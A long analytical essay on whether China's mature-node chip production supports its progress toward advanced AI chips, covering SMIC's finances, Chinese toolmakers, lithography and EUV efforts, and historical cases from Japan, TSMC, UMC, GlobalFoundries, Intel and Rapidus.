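China doesn't stand out on this measure, which counts against the idea that only China subsidises chips. But the gap could reflect anything outside the equation that makes wafers cheaper. It is also measured against Taiwan, and the OECD found that Taiwan gives its chip firms major support too. Every other country, including the United States, comes out cheaper than Taiwan, which seems odd. Perhaps TSMC charged a premium for reliability that the model counted as higher costs.

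The estimates also leave out most of the funding that would pay for a new process. They exclude research subsidies, as Goldberg and colleagues state, and the OECD found that most of the direct budget support it could identify went to research. The estimates may also miss equity injections that build a factory or keep a loss-making one open, because these don't necessarily lower the cost of making another wafer. The figures are averages for 2004 to 2019, so they miss the increase in support that many governments, including China's, made from 2020.

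Even if the 6 percent saving is accurate, it is small next to SMIC's investment. On production costs of about $7 billion in 2025, it would be worth a little under $0.5 billion, less than an average month of that year's capital spending. SMIC covers the rest with equity and loans.

### Has AI turned the flow around?

In 2026, demand for AI raised the profits of mature lines. An AI data centre needs many chips besides its processors, including ones that manage power. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that orders for AI-related power, specialty memory and controller chips had pushed third-quarter revenue above the company's forecast (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Hua Hong's president, Bai Peng, also credited AI for his company's record second-quarter revenue (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit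 jumps nearly 262%*). Both men have an interest in linking their companies to AI, but the companies' results did improve.

When a factory is nearly full, a bit more revenue adds a lot of profit. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter, up from 93.7 percent in the second. Revenue rose by $184 million while production costs fell slightly, so all of the extra revenue became gross profit. Average revenue per wafer was about 11 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because SMIC sold a more expensive mix of chips. In August, SMIC had told customers to expect "fairer pricing", which *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes as a price rise during a shortage.

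The shortage doesn't extend to all mature chips. Wei said in July that, apart from areas such as power management and image sensors, demand for commodity mature chips was "not that strong". Chinese buyers made up 90.8 percent of SMIC's sales, and many want domestic suppliers, so TSMC can't compete for them as freely. Zhao expects capacity to stay tight until the middle or second half of 2028. SMIC forecasts that its gross margin will fall to between 26 and 28 percent in the fourth quarter, partly because of depreciation on new capacity.

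Part of the money made on mature chips now comes from AI demand, and some of it may then go into advanced lines. This makes 2026 a poor test of whether profits from mature chips pay for advanced ones. If SMIC's mature-chip profits and its AI chip output both rise this year, AI demand could have caused both.

### When mature profits matter

A firm most needs profits from older chips when it can't raise money any other way. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like TSMC's planned 1.4nm one, build the capacity and reach high volume. A private foundry has to fund those years from earnings, loans or new shares, and lenders may be reluctant if no customers have committed to the new process. Even a foundry with revenue from older processes may decide that the return doesn't justify the investment, as UMC did in 2018 when it stopped developing processes more advanced than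 its 14nm/12nm generation.

Customers who want the chips badly enough can take over some of the cost. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called TeraFab, and TSMC is in talks to work with it, on the condition that TSMC runs any factory involved. Large advance orders similarly make it safer for a foundry to build before it has sold anything.

China's government wants advanced chips whether or not they make money, so an extra $1 billion of mature profit at SMIC would probably replace public money more than it would add to advanced capacity. SMIC also has less to buy with the money, because it can't get an EUV machine at any price. It can spend more on DUV machines, Chinese-made tools and research, or cover the losses on wafers with poor yields.

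Earnings from mature processes would become more important if Chinese governments ran short of money or lost patience with those losses. But if AI demand fell at the same time, SMIC would lose much of the extra profit its mature lines are making now.

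## Do older processes train toolmakers and suppliers for advanced ones?

SMIC can't import some machines at any price, so Chinese toolmakers have to build them. These toolmakers now do well in etching and cleaning, and mature factories probably helped them improve. They are still far behind in lithography, and SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML machines.

### Breaking in a new machine

A toolmaker can test an etching machine in its own laboratory, but running one day and night for a year would cost too much, whereas a chip factory does so as part of its normal work. Over thousands of wafers, seals wear out, residue builds up on the chamber walls, and the machine drifts from its settings. The toolmaker's engineers trace each fault and fix it in the next machine they sell. JP Morgan analysts made this point about China's first home-grown immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer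 of water to get finer patterns. In The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), they say that what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the layer below.

The chipmaker pays for a new machine's faults until they are fixed, and those faults cost much less on a mature line. Rhodium Group puts the price of a mature wafer at a few hundred dollars and that of a 2nm or 3nm wafer at $20,000 to $50,000. If a new machine ruins 50 wafers out of 10,000, the factory loses $25,000 at $500 a wafer and $1 million at $20,000 a wafer.

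Mature chips also tend to be smaller. If the machine adds 0.02 fatal flaws per square centimetre, the yield formula implies that it ruins 0.2 percent of microcontroller dies measuring 0.1 cm² and about 15 percent of AI processor dies measuring 8 cm².

But that tolerance also limits what the toolmaker can learn. A factory that loses 0.2 percent of its microcontrollers may never notice the flaws, let alone help remove them. Mature lines are good at exposing breakdowns, leaks, worn parts and software faults, but much worse at showing whether a machine is precise enough for 7nm.

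### Naura's etching machines

SMIC ran mature lines for years without giving Chinese toolmakers much business. A former employee of Naura told Reuters that factories like SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". The former employee, quoted in Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), said this changed with the US export restrictions of 2023. By December 2025, Naura had installed etching machines on a 14nm process and was testing them on SMIC's 7nm line. If the 2023 date is right, Naura went from getting little business at SMIC to a 7nm trial there in under three years.

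One of Reuters' sources credited a government rule with speeding this up. A chipmaker that wants state approval to build or expand a factory must show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Officials haven't published the rule, but they typically reject applications that fall short. They eventually want factories to use only Chinese equipment. They relax the rule for advanced lines, because Chinese firms don't yet make everything those lines need. The rule therefore applies most strictly to mature factories, and gives toolmakers a large market where early faults are tolerable.

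This is reasonable evidence that mature factories help toolmakers advance, though the sources are anonymous and a trial at 7nm isn't volume production. The rule also can't explain much of what Naura had already learned, because chipmakers had heard about it only "in recent months" when Reuters reported it.

Naura's engineers may have learned as much from advanced memory and from machines made by the American toolmaker Lam Research as from 28nm lines. Naura supplies etching machines for memory chips with more than 300 layers, which need very deep, narrow holes. When Lam could no longer service some of its machines in China, Naura developed replacements for a worn part, the chuck that holds the wafer in place.

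### Where Chinese tools have gained

Chinese-made machines were about 35 percent of those installed at factories in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent in 2024, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. The government's target for 2025 was 30 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. The share by value was lower, at about 23 percent of what Chinese firms spent on new equipment, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese makers probably sell simpler machines, and they compete hard on price.

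Shares vary widely by type of tool. The table takes domestic shares from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* and from the research firm Yole Group. World shares are from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, by Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Type of tool | Chinese makers' share in China, 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | Share in China, 2025 (Yole Group) | Share of world market, 2025 (Dohmen and Feldgoise) |
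|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | over 40% | over 30%, with cleaning | 10.2%, with cleaning |
| Deposition (adding thin films) | over 40% | over 30% | 9.8% |
| Polishing | – | over 30% | 12.6% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% | about 12% | – |
| Lithography | 18% | – | 0.2% |

The world shares are a check on the domestic ones. China accounted for about a third of ASML's system sales in 2025. If it bought a similar share of other tools, and Chinese makers sold almost everything at home, then 10 percent of the world market is about 30 percent of the Chinese one. That fits Yole's figures for etching and deposition. For lithography, the same calculation gives a domestic share of 0.6 percent, far below the 18 percent figure. That figure is probably a share of the number of machines, regardless of price, and Tom's Hardware says most of them are for older processes and for packaging, the stage when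 finished dies go into their cases.

None of these shares is specific to advanced processes. The Chinese share on SMIC's 7nm lines is probably lower, since the 50 percent rule is looser for advanced processes. Similarly, the flash-memory maker YMTC still depends on foreign tools for its advanced chips, even though Chinese tools already make up more than 50 percent of those at its third factory in Wuhan and it is aiming for 70 percent (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

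The gains in etching go back several years. CSET found that Chinese firms' share of the dry etching market rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024. Naura, which by 2025 was the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of that year, compared with 6.1 billion in all of 2020. Its smaller rival AMEC, which also makes etching machines, now has more than five times its 2020 revenue.

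Supplying older factories prepares toolmakers for advanced etching better than for advanced inspection. An etching machine for 7nm has much in common with one for 28nm, including its pumps, its vacuum chamber and the robot that moves the wafers. An inspection machine for 7nm has to find flaws too small to matter on a 28nm chip, so 28nm factories have little use for it and its maker gets little practice from supplying them. Lithography has the same problem, because the machine's main purpose is to print fine patterns.

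Chinese chipmakers work around the EUV ban with multiple patterning, which adds etching and deposition steps. SMIC's 7nm process therefore relies heavily on the kinds of machine that Chinese firms make best, but it still depends on the lithography machine for accurate overlay.

Demand from older processes has also helped Chinese makers of silicon wafers and photomasks, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Their experience probably carries over in part too. For instance, a mask maker that supplies 28nm lines has to learn to match several masks to each other before it can supply a process that prints one layer in stages.

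### Lithography

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been China's main lithography company, but the country's mature factories haven't helped it advance far. Its most advanced machine on sale is for 90nm-class chips. It announced a 28nm-capable machine in 2023, but no factory has used it in production. Even in i-line machines, an older type for mature chips, SMEE has only about 4 percent of the world market, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. This isn't quite a fair test of whether older processes train toolmakers, because a toolmaker learns from factories only if they buy its machines, and most bought from ASML or Nikon.

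Orders have picked up since, though less than their number suggests. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan, or an average of 2 million yuan ($290,000) each. Most must have been for parts or minor equipment, because a single DUV machine of an older type cost about 110 million yuan in SMEE's December 2025 government contract.

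The more important development is a new state-owned company, Aishengna, which has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It began producing immersion DUV machines in 2026 and plans to make about five this year and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are due to test the first machines on production lines. SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, and the Financial Times compared that design to one ASML launched in 2008. Aishengna still imports many key components from Japan, and late deliveries have limited this year's output.

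Even at its planned 2027 rate of 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need six and a half years to make the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML ships in a typical year. In June, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing don't show that the forecast was wrong, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, treats the announcement as an embarrassment for the group.

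Still, these machines will be a much better test of whether mature lines train toolmakers, because they suit both 28nm and 7nm lines. The obvious place to work out their faults is at 28nm, and Rhodium found that China was adding capacity fastest at 20 to 40nm. If Aishengna's machines become reliable on those lines and then move on to 7nm, mature production will have contributed directly to AI chips.

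### EUV

Chinese EUV work has benefited much less from mature factories. In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype that generates EUV light, according to *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah. As of August 2026, the prototype hadn't exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

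Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and Reuters' sources said copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without them. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates take apart EUV and DUV components to work out how to copy them. Old equipment has therefore supplied parts and designs, which it can do without anyone using it to make 28nm chips. The largest remaining gap is in the optics. The team has struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes to focus light in EUV machines.

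The start-up Langdao Silex presented the newest hardware, a prototype EUV light source, in October 2026. It produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. All else equal, each wafer would need about 40 times as long under the light. Langdao Silex says 90 percent of the components are Chinese and it will have a commercial product in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

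Those experts and Reuters' sources could both be right. A prototype might print a few working chips in 2030 and still be years from running in a factory. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019. Chinese engineers should need less time, since they have ASML's machines to copy.

### Moving machines from 28nm to 7nm

Mature factories also own machines that could help make AI chips. The immersion DUV machines that print 28nm chips can also print 7nm ones, and Rhodium calls the line between tools for mature and advanced chips a "blurry divide". A country that buys hundreds of these machines for 28nm could later move some of them to 7nm.

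Immersion machines print fewer wafers at 7nm than at 28nm, though, because multiple patterning takes more lithography time per wafer. As an invented example, suppose four machines can make 400,000 exposures a month between them. If a 28nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures, they can print 40,000 wafers a month. If a 7nm wafer needs 40, they can print only 10,000, and the factory has to give up all of its 28nm output to do so. It would also need extra etching and deposition machines for the additional steps.

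This effect depends on how many suitable machines the country owns, which cumulative output doesn't measure. It has little to do with learning. An unused machine is as useful for 7nm as one that has printed a million 28nm wafers, and probably more useful, since it has less wear. A firm also can't use one machine in two factories at once, as it can with a lesson.

There is good evidence that the stock of machines matters. CSIS attributes China's 7nm chips to DUV machines that chipmakers stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect. That stock is large, as China imported about $35 billion of chip tools from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, according to KrASIA, though the figure includes other kinds of tool. But CSIS describes chipmakers stockpiling machines for advanced use, not taking them out of working 28nm lines.

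SMIC has little commercial reason to take machines out of its mature lines now, when its factories are almost full. Some older immersion machines may also lack the overlay accuracy that 7nm needs. In an emergency, the Chinese government could still order SMIC to move machines to advanced production, so the mature lines are at least a reserve of equipment.

### What a foreign supplier brings

When ASML's engineers fix a problem at TSMC, Samsung or Intel, the company can build the solution into every machine it sells afterwards, so buyers benefit from lessons learned in other firms' factories. This may partly explain the learning between foundries that Goldberg and colleagues estimated. A firm that loses access to ASML loses those lessons as well as the machines, and can't recover them by making more 28nm wafers.

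This objection to the "base" argument seems right for lithography. By the end of 2027, Aishengna will have experience from about 25 machines, most of them new, while ASML ships five times that many every year to the world's best chipmakers. Aishengna can learn what goes wrong at 28nm from China's mature lines, but TSMC's engineers learned that long ago.

China hasn't yet had to do without ASML altogether. It accounted for about 16 percent of the company's net sales in the first half of 2026, mostly for less advanced DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the ones they already own. Chinese factories have been preparing by turning to independent engineers and grey-market parts. If the bill became law, SMIC's 7nm output would depend on how long the company could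 keep its existing machines running.

### Customers with no alternative

The reply is that Chinese toolmakers needed the restrictions because they had few customers without them. The former Naura employee's account supports this. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* also cites industry insiders who say that US-led controls hastened the industry's growth. Tom's Hardware puts the domestic share of equipment at about 10 percent three years before it reached 35 percent. CSET's figures for 2019 to 2024 show that some of the growth began earlier, but it clearly sped up.

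For etching and cleaning, the case that older processes train toolmakers is stronger than the case against it. Chinese machines were close enough to foreign ones that factories could use them, find their faults and send them back for improvement. Chinese lithography machines were so far behind that factories kept their ASML machines and bought more while they could.

The reply also weakens the original argument for older processes. SMIC's mature lines existed long before 2023, but for most of that time it was foreign toolmakers who learned from them. A Chinese toolmaker learns from a 28nm wafer only if the wafer passes through a Chinese machine, so China's total mature output greatly overstates its toolmakers' experience. If Beijing dropped its rule and Washington dropped its controls, the same factories might go back to buying American tools.

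Even the experience that Chinese toolmakers do get is divided among many firms. An industry association official told Yicai that dozens of firms make equipment for every process step, with no major differences between their products. If ten firms each sell a similar etching machine to a few factories, each firm sees only a fraction of the faults. Competition also reduces the money available for improvements. Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly didn't rise (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). In March 2026, executives including the head of Naura and a co-founder of SMIC called the industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation.

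Mature factories may now matter less to toolmakers than they used to. Chinese toolmakers have record orders into 2027, and *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) attributes the demand to AI-driven investment in advanced memory, logic chips and packaging. A toolmaker with a machine on trial at 7nm will learn more about 7nm from that trial than from another hundred machines at 28nm.

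## Which firms and countries moved from older processes to the frontier, and which did not?

Making older chips in volume didn't keep UMC or GlobalFoundries at the frontier, and both stopped developing newer processes in 2018. TSMC and SMIC also made older chips and did advance, but they had foreign technology and recent experience as well, either their own or their recruits'. He Pengyu's main example is Japan's memory industry.

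### Japan's calculator chips

In the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese companies sold calculators but imported most of the chips from the United States. In He Pengyu's account, American chipmakers neglected these customers because chips for mainframe computers were more profitable. The calculator companies turned to Japanese suppliers and pressed them for lower prices and faster delivery, and the suppliers became very good at mass-producing chips cheaply and with high yields. When these suppliers moved into memory chips, American firms suspected them of selling below cost, but the Japanese factories did have better yields. Demand surged in 1983 and 1984, Japanese firms expanded quickly, and by 1986 they dominated the market.

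But the cheap calculator chips of that time were made on fairly new processes, because calculator makers wanted as many transistors on one chip as a factory could manage. Intel developed its first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, for the Japanese calculator company Busicom. Today's mature chips are made on much older processes. A cheap 28nm microcontroller, for example, uses a process about 15 years old.

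He Pengyu's account also depends on the change from NMOS circuits to CMOS, which uses less power. Most American memory makers used NMOS, while Japanese firms adopted CMOS because it suited portable devices. They had most of the world's CMOS know-how by the time denser memory chips made power consumption a problem. But Japanese firms took the lead with 64K DRAMs, most of which still used NMOS, so CMOS better explains how they kept their lead than how they gained it.

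If He Pengyu is right about CMOS, work on calculators gave Japanese firms early practice in a technology that frontier chips later used. China's 28nm lines give practice in flat transistors, which frontier chips no longer use. He Pengyu sees other opportunities in chip design and packaging, and Chinese firms are more likely to get early practice in a future frontier technology there than in 28nm manufacturing.

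Goldberg and colleagues give the state more weight than calculators in explaining Japan's progress. From the 1950s, the trade ministry, MITI, decided which firms could license foreign chip technology, and the government guaranteed the payments. The government forced changes that favoured the Japanese firm in 40 percent of the cases submitted to it. American antitrust policy also helped by making the technology easier to get.

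Both accounts could be true, since a firm can license a process and still need years of calculator orders to learn to use it well. If so, the calculator business was only part of the cause, and we can't tell from Japan's experience what that business would have achieved without the licenses.

Japan's later decline is harder to fit into the argument for older processes. Its share of the world chip market has fallen from about 50 percent in the 1980s to under 10 percent, according to Okasaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*. He Pengyu blames trade agreements with the United States, which set aside a fifth of the Japanese market for foreign chips and restricted price cuts, and says that Japanese firms then concentrated too much on cutting-edge technology. Yet Japanese firms kept plenty of older factories and went on making microcontrollers,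 image sensors and power chips. Their own logic processes stalled at around 40nm, and years of further production at 40nm and above didn't return them to the frontier.

### Technology from abroad

Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

Taiwan's government set up a pilot plant in the 1970s with the American company RCA. It then passed the technology to private industry through licences and new companies, including UMC and TSMC. In South Korea, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and each bought American companies for access to their engineers. Japanese firms shared much less with the Koreans because they saw them as future competitors.

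China has also sought foreign partners since the 1980s, with less success. Goldberg and colleagues favour an explanation from the researcher John Minnich. Until the 2010s, Chinese demand for chips came mostly from factories making goods for export, so the government couldn't offer foreign firms a large home market in exchange for technology, and it repeatedly failed to get the partners it wanted. China used many of the same policies as its neighbours but had less access to foreign technology and made less progress. This is fairly good evidence that access matters, though China differed from Taiwan and South Korea in many other ways.

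The finding shows how countries have usually succeeded, but it is weaker evidence of what is possible. Chipmaking began in the United States, so every later entrant had something to copy and little reason to start from nothing. The finding is also about how countries founded a chip industry. China already has one, with thousands of trained engineers, and might need less help with the next step than with the first.

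The American chip industry grew by selling its newest products. The US military bought 72 percent of the integrated circuits produced in 1965, when the technology was only a few years old, and required its contractors to share what they learned. This guaranteed buyer for frontier chips gave American firms the volume that He Pengyu hopes mature chips will provide.

### Two companies from one laboratory

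A large business in older processes was not enough to keep UMC at the frontier. UMC and TSMC came out of the same government laboratory, in 1980 and 1987 respectively. They drew on the same pool of Taiwanese engineers and the same early foreign technology, and both became large foundries with many older lines. In 2018, TSMC brought its 7nm process into volume production, while UMC stopped developing processes more advanced than its 14nm/12nm generation.

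TSMC kept up with each generation. In Goldberg and colleagues' chart of its revenue by process from 1997, a new process typically grows quickly to a large share of sales, then shrinks slowly over many years as newer ones take over. TSMC's engineers therefore came to each new process with recent, high-volume experience of the one before. Even so, the company took about three decades to go from follower to leader. UMC had much less experience to build on when it went straight from 28nm to 14nm.

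TSMC's history also shows why leading firms tend to have a lot of mature capacity. TSMC has many 28nm lines because it succeeded early at 28nm, when that was the frontier, and kept the lines running afterwards. Its mature capacity is largely a result of its success, so anyone who sees that leaders have more older factories and concludes that those factories made them leaders may have cause and effect backwards. China is building 28nm lines long after the frontier moved on, so its engineers are not getting the experience that TSMC's engineers got in 2011.

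### GlobalFoundries stops

GlobalFoundries had even more advantages than UMC. It began in 2009 with the factories of the processor company AMD, bought the Singaporean foundry Chartered, and took over IBM's chip business in 2015, along with many experienced engineers. The government of Abu Dhabi owned it through an investment company. When its own 14nm process failed, GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's and used it to produce chips in volume for AMD. It had also begun installing EUV machines.

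In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped work on 7nm and said it would invest instead in chips for which it had more customers. It never brought 7nm into volume production, so nobody knows what its yields would have been, and the decision is weak evidence about whether its older lines had taught its engineers anything useful. The decision does count against the idea that a large mature business leads naturally to an advanced one. For years the company had followed something like He Pengyu's "twin-track approach", running older lines while developing 7nm, and it still concluded that 7nm wasn't worth the cost.

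GlobalFoundries and UMC have since spent eight more years making mature chips without returning to the frontier. They haven't tried to return, so this is weak evidence about how much that experience would help. It does show that a firm can do well making mature chips without using them as a step toward more advanced ones.

### Intel's long wait for 10nm

Intel had ample money and experience, and in 2014 its 14nm process led the world. It planned to follow with 10nm around 2016 but didn't ship 10nm chips in volume until 2019. Its 10nm yields remained too low throughout the delay, even though it was making enormous numbers of 14nm chips.

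Intel's case is stronger evidence against the value of old experience than UMC's or GlobalFoundries', because Intel's experience came from 14nm, the generation just before. The most likely explanation is that Intel changed too much at once. It tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, using new materials and complicated multiple patterning with DUV machines. The extra defects came mainly from these new steps, so making more 14nm chips couldn't remove them.

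Goldberg and colleagues cite Intel's 14nm and 10nm processes as successes of learning by doing, in which repeated testing overcame serious manufacturing problems. Intel did solve them, but only after the delay had let TSMC overtake it. Patel and Koch (2024) write in *Clash of the Foundries* that in the years that followed, chip designers had all noteworthy leading-edge logic chips made on TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes, and that even Intel did so with its own designs.

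Intel has since recovered some ground. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while the first TSMC 2nm device wasn't due until the third. An earlier launch doesn't imply better yields, however. Patel and Koch describe Samsung's yields as poor ever since 7nm, although Samsung has EUV machines, plenty of money and a huge memory business. Deep experience may help a firm survive a failed process, but it has not prevented such failures.

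Intel's trouble matters for SMIC, which also has to rely on multiple patterning with DUV.

### How SMIC reached 7nm

SMIC began making 14nm chips in volume in late 2019. A 7nm-class SMIC chip was found in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and in 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a processor made on SMIC's N+2, a more developed 7nm process. TechInsights has since confirmed that a newer Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, is made on N+3.

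The dates fit poorly with the claim that China's expansion in mature chips drove this progress. By He Pengyu's own account, Chinese-owned companies made only 5 percent of the world's chips in 2020, and the rapid expansion began with the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021. SMIC was already making 14nm chips by then, and its first 7nm chips followed too soon for it to have learned much from the new factories. The expansion could have helped with the later N+3 process. SMIC presumably learned to run a good factory during its nearly two decades of mature production before 14nm, but that production predates the expansion.

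SMIC also had help from people with experience of the process it was trying to learn. In 2017, it appointed as co-chief executive Liang Mong-song, who had worked on process development at both TSMC and Samsung. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) also points to the many engineers SMIC recruited from TSMC. An engineer who spent two years fixing a FinFET process at TSMC already knows many things that don't work, and SMIC couldn't have learned those by making any number of 28nm wafers.

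#### Machines bought for "28nm"

Patel and colleagues say that SMIC could also use essentially the same tools that TSMC and Intel had used at 7nm. The most important was ASML's 1980i, an immersion DUV machine that China could still import in 2023. TSMC had used it to raise its 7nm output to more than 100,000 wafers a month.

SMIC obtained other tools, for etching, deposition and measurement, as equipment for 28nm production. Patel and colleagues allege that SMIC misled its suppliers and moved many of these tools to 7nm, leaving its 28nm expansion much smaller than it had claimed.

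If the allegation is true, mature factories helped SMIC's advanced programme by giving it a lawful reason to buy machines. SMIC can use that reason only while the rules allow sales for mature use. Patel and colleagues don't publish documents to support the claim, and they wrote to argue for tighter controls. But the claim fits the evidence that Chinese firms stockpiled imported machines, and access to machines may be the largest direct contribution that mature factories have made to Chinese AI chips.

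SMIC didn't need many lithography machines to get started. Patel and colleagues expected its first 7nm factory to have 15 immersion machines, each able to print about 165 wafer layers an hour. If every wafer needed 60 layers printed this way, 15 machines running nonstop could finish just under 30,000 wafers a month. Only about 40 of those layers are critical, so the factory could reach the same output with its machines idle a third of the time.

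#### Good enough for phones

Patel and colleagues had heard that the defect density of N+2 was about 0.14 flaws per square centimetre, and they put TSMC's at about half that for its comparable processes. They call their own figure hearsay. If it is roughly right, the simple yield formula gives these results:

| Die area | SMIC at 0.14 | TSMC at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (about the size of a phone processor) | 87% | 93% |
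| 8 cm² (a large AI processor) | 33% | 57% |

The formula leaves out dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power, so real yields would be lower. Still, it shows how SMIC could do well with phone chips and struggle with AI chips on the same process. SMIC would get almost as many good phone dies from a wafer as TSMC, but little more than half as many good AI dies.

Patel and colleagues forecast that if export controls didn't change, SMIC would make a 5nm-class chip in 2025 or 2026 and large AI chips soon afterwards. SMIC's N+3 process arrived on about that schedule, at least for phones. TechInsights expects low yields on large AI dies, partly because the process is new and partly because of the limits of DUV lithography. Practice can fix the problems that come from newness, but not those that come from DUV.

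SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, now makes a more modest case for mature chips, arguing mainly that niche chips are worth making for their own sake. In TrendForce's *SMIC Founder Says China May Gain Edge in Niche Chips*, Chang calls it a misconception to judge success by 3nm or 2nm alone, and thinks niche chips could strengthen China's industry overall.

### Rapidus tries to start at 2nm

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2nm chips in Hokkaido. It has no older production lines of its own, and no foundry has started at the frontier this way before. If a firm must make mature chips in volume before it can make frontier ones, Rapidus should fail.

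Rapidus's transistor design comes from IBM, which first demonstrated a 2nm chip in 2021. TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* describes Rapidus as commercialising that technology. IBM has never made the 2nm design in volume, because it gave up its chip factories when GlobalFoundries took them over. Rapidus therefore gets a process that hasn't been through several years of fixes on a busy production line. This is a serious disadvantage, since even firms with their own factories lose knowledge when they move a process out of development.

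Money has been less of a problem so far, thanks to the Japanese government, whose support Okasaka and Nussey put at about $15 billion. Private investors have been more cautious. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (February 2026) reported total investment in Rapidus shares of 267.6 billion yen, including 167.6 billion from 32 mostly private companies. Rapidus is aiming for around 1 trillion yen in private equity and over 2 trillion yen in other private financing, according to Argus Media.

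#### Customers without orders

Rapidus had an EUV machine running and a 2nm prototype by July 2026, but no customer had committed to buying in volume (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). In March it was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them preliminary prices (TrendForce, 2026, *Rapidus Reportedly Secures ¥167.6B Private Funding*). Fujitsu and IBM Japan may eventually have Rapidus make AI chips, with state support for the designs (The Nation, Thailand, *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*).

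An executive at a potential Rapidus customer told Okasaka and Nussey that their company couldn't move all its orders from TSMC, because it might not be able to go back if Rapidus failed. An established foundry's record would ease this worry. Some of the benefit of making older chips may therefore be customers' trust, which measures of yield or cost wouldn't include.

#### Trouble with memory cells

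In November 2026, Bloomberg's sources said that Rapidus had not yet made a working SRAM cell, according to *日本2nm，悬了！* (金融界, 2026). SRAM is fast memory built into a processor. Each cell needs several transistors with closely matched electrical properties, and a processor may contain hundreds of millions of cells. Rapidus had needed to reach this stage by the summer to keep to its schedule. It had already shown that individual transistors worked, but *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) explains that combining them into memory cells seems to be much harder.

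On 3 December, Rapidus postponed its most advanced chips, which are for AI data centres, to the year ending March 2029 or later. It still plans to start making standard 2nm chips for cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028 (Design & Reuse's *Japan’s Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028*). Rapidus attributes the delay to AI customers raising their requirements, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

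That may be true, but it is probably not the whole reason. Nikkei, as relayed by 凤凰网, also reports slow progress on memory cells and problems with the techniques needed for stable production. In October, chief executive Atsuyoshi Koike had said that preparations were on schedule. Starting with easier chips is normal, though, and TSMC does it too.

If Rapidus makes 2nm chips with good yields, it will show that a firm doesn't need older lines of its own, but if it fails, the cause will be unclear, because it also lacks experience at 3nm and 5nm and has few customers. The SRAM problem involves a transistor shape that isn't used at 28nm, so 28nm lines would probably have helped only by giving engineers general practice in tracing faults. Samsung and Intel, which already sell 2nm-class chips, had years of practice with FinFETs first.

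### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Older processes | Generation just before | Money | Foreign technology and experienced staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan in memory, to 1986 | Large, in calculator chips | Yes | Company and state | American licences | Took the lead |
| TSMC | Large | Yes, each time | Strong sales of new chips | RCA technology at the start; foreign tools | Led from about 2018 |
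| UMC | Large | Limited before 14nm | Judged the next step too costly | Same start as TSMC | Stopped in 2018 |
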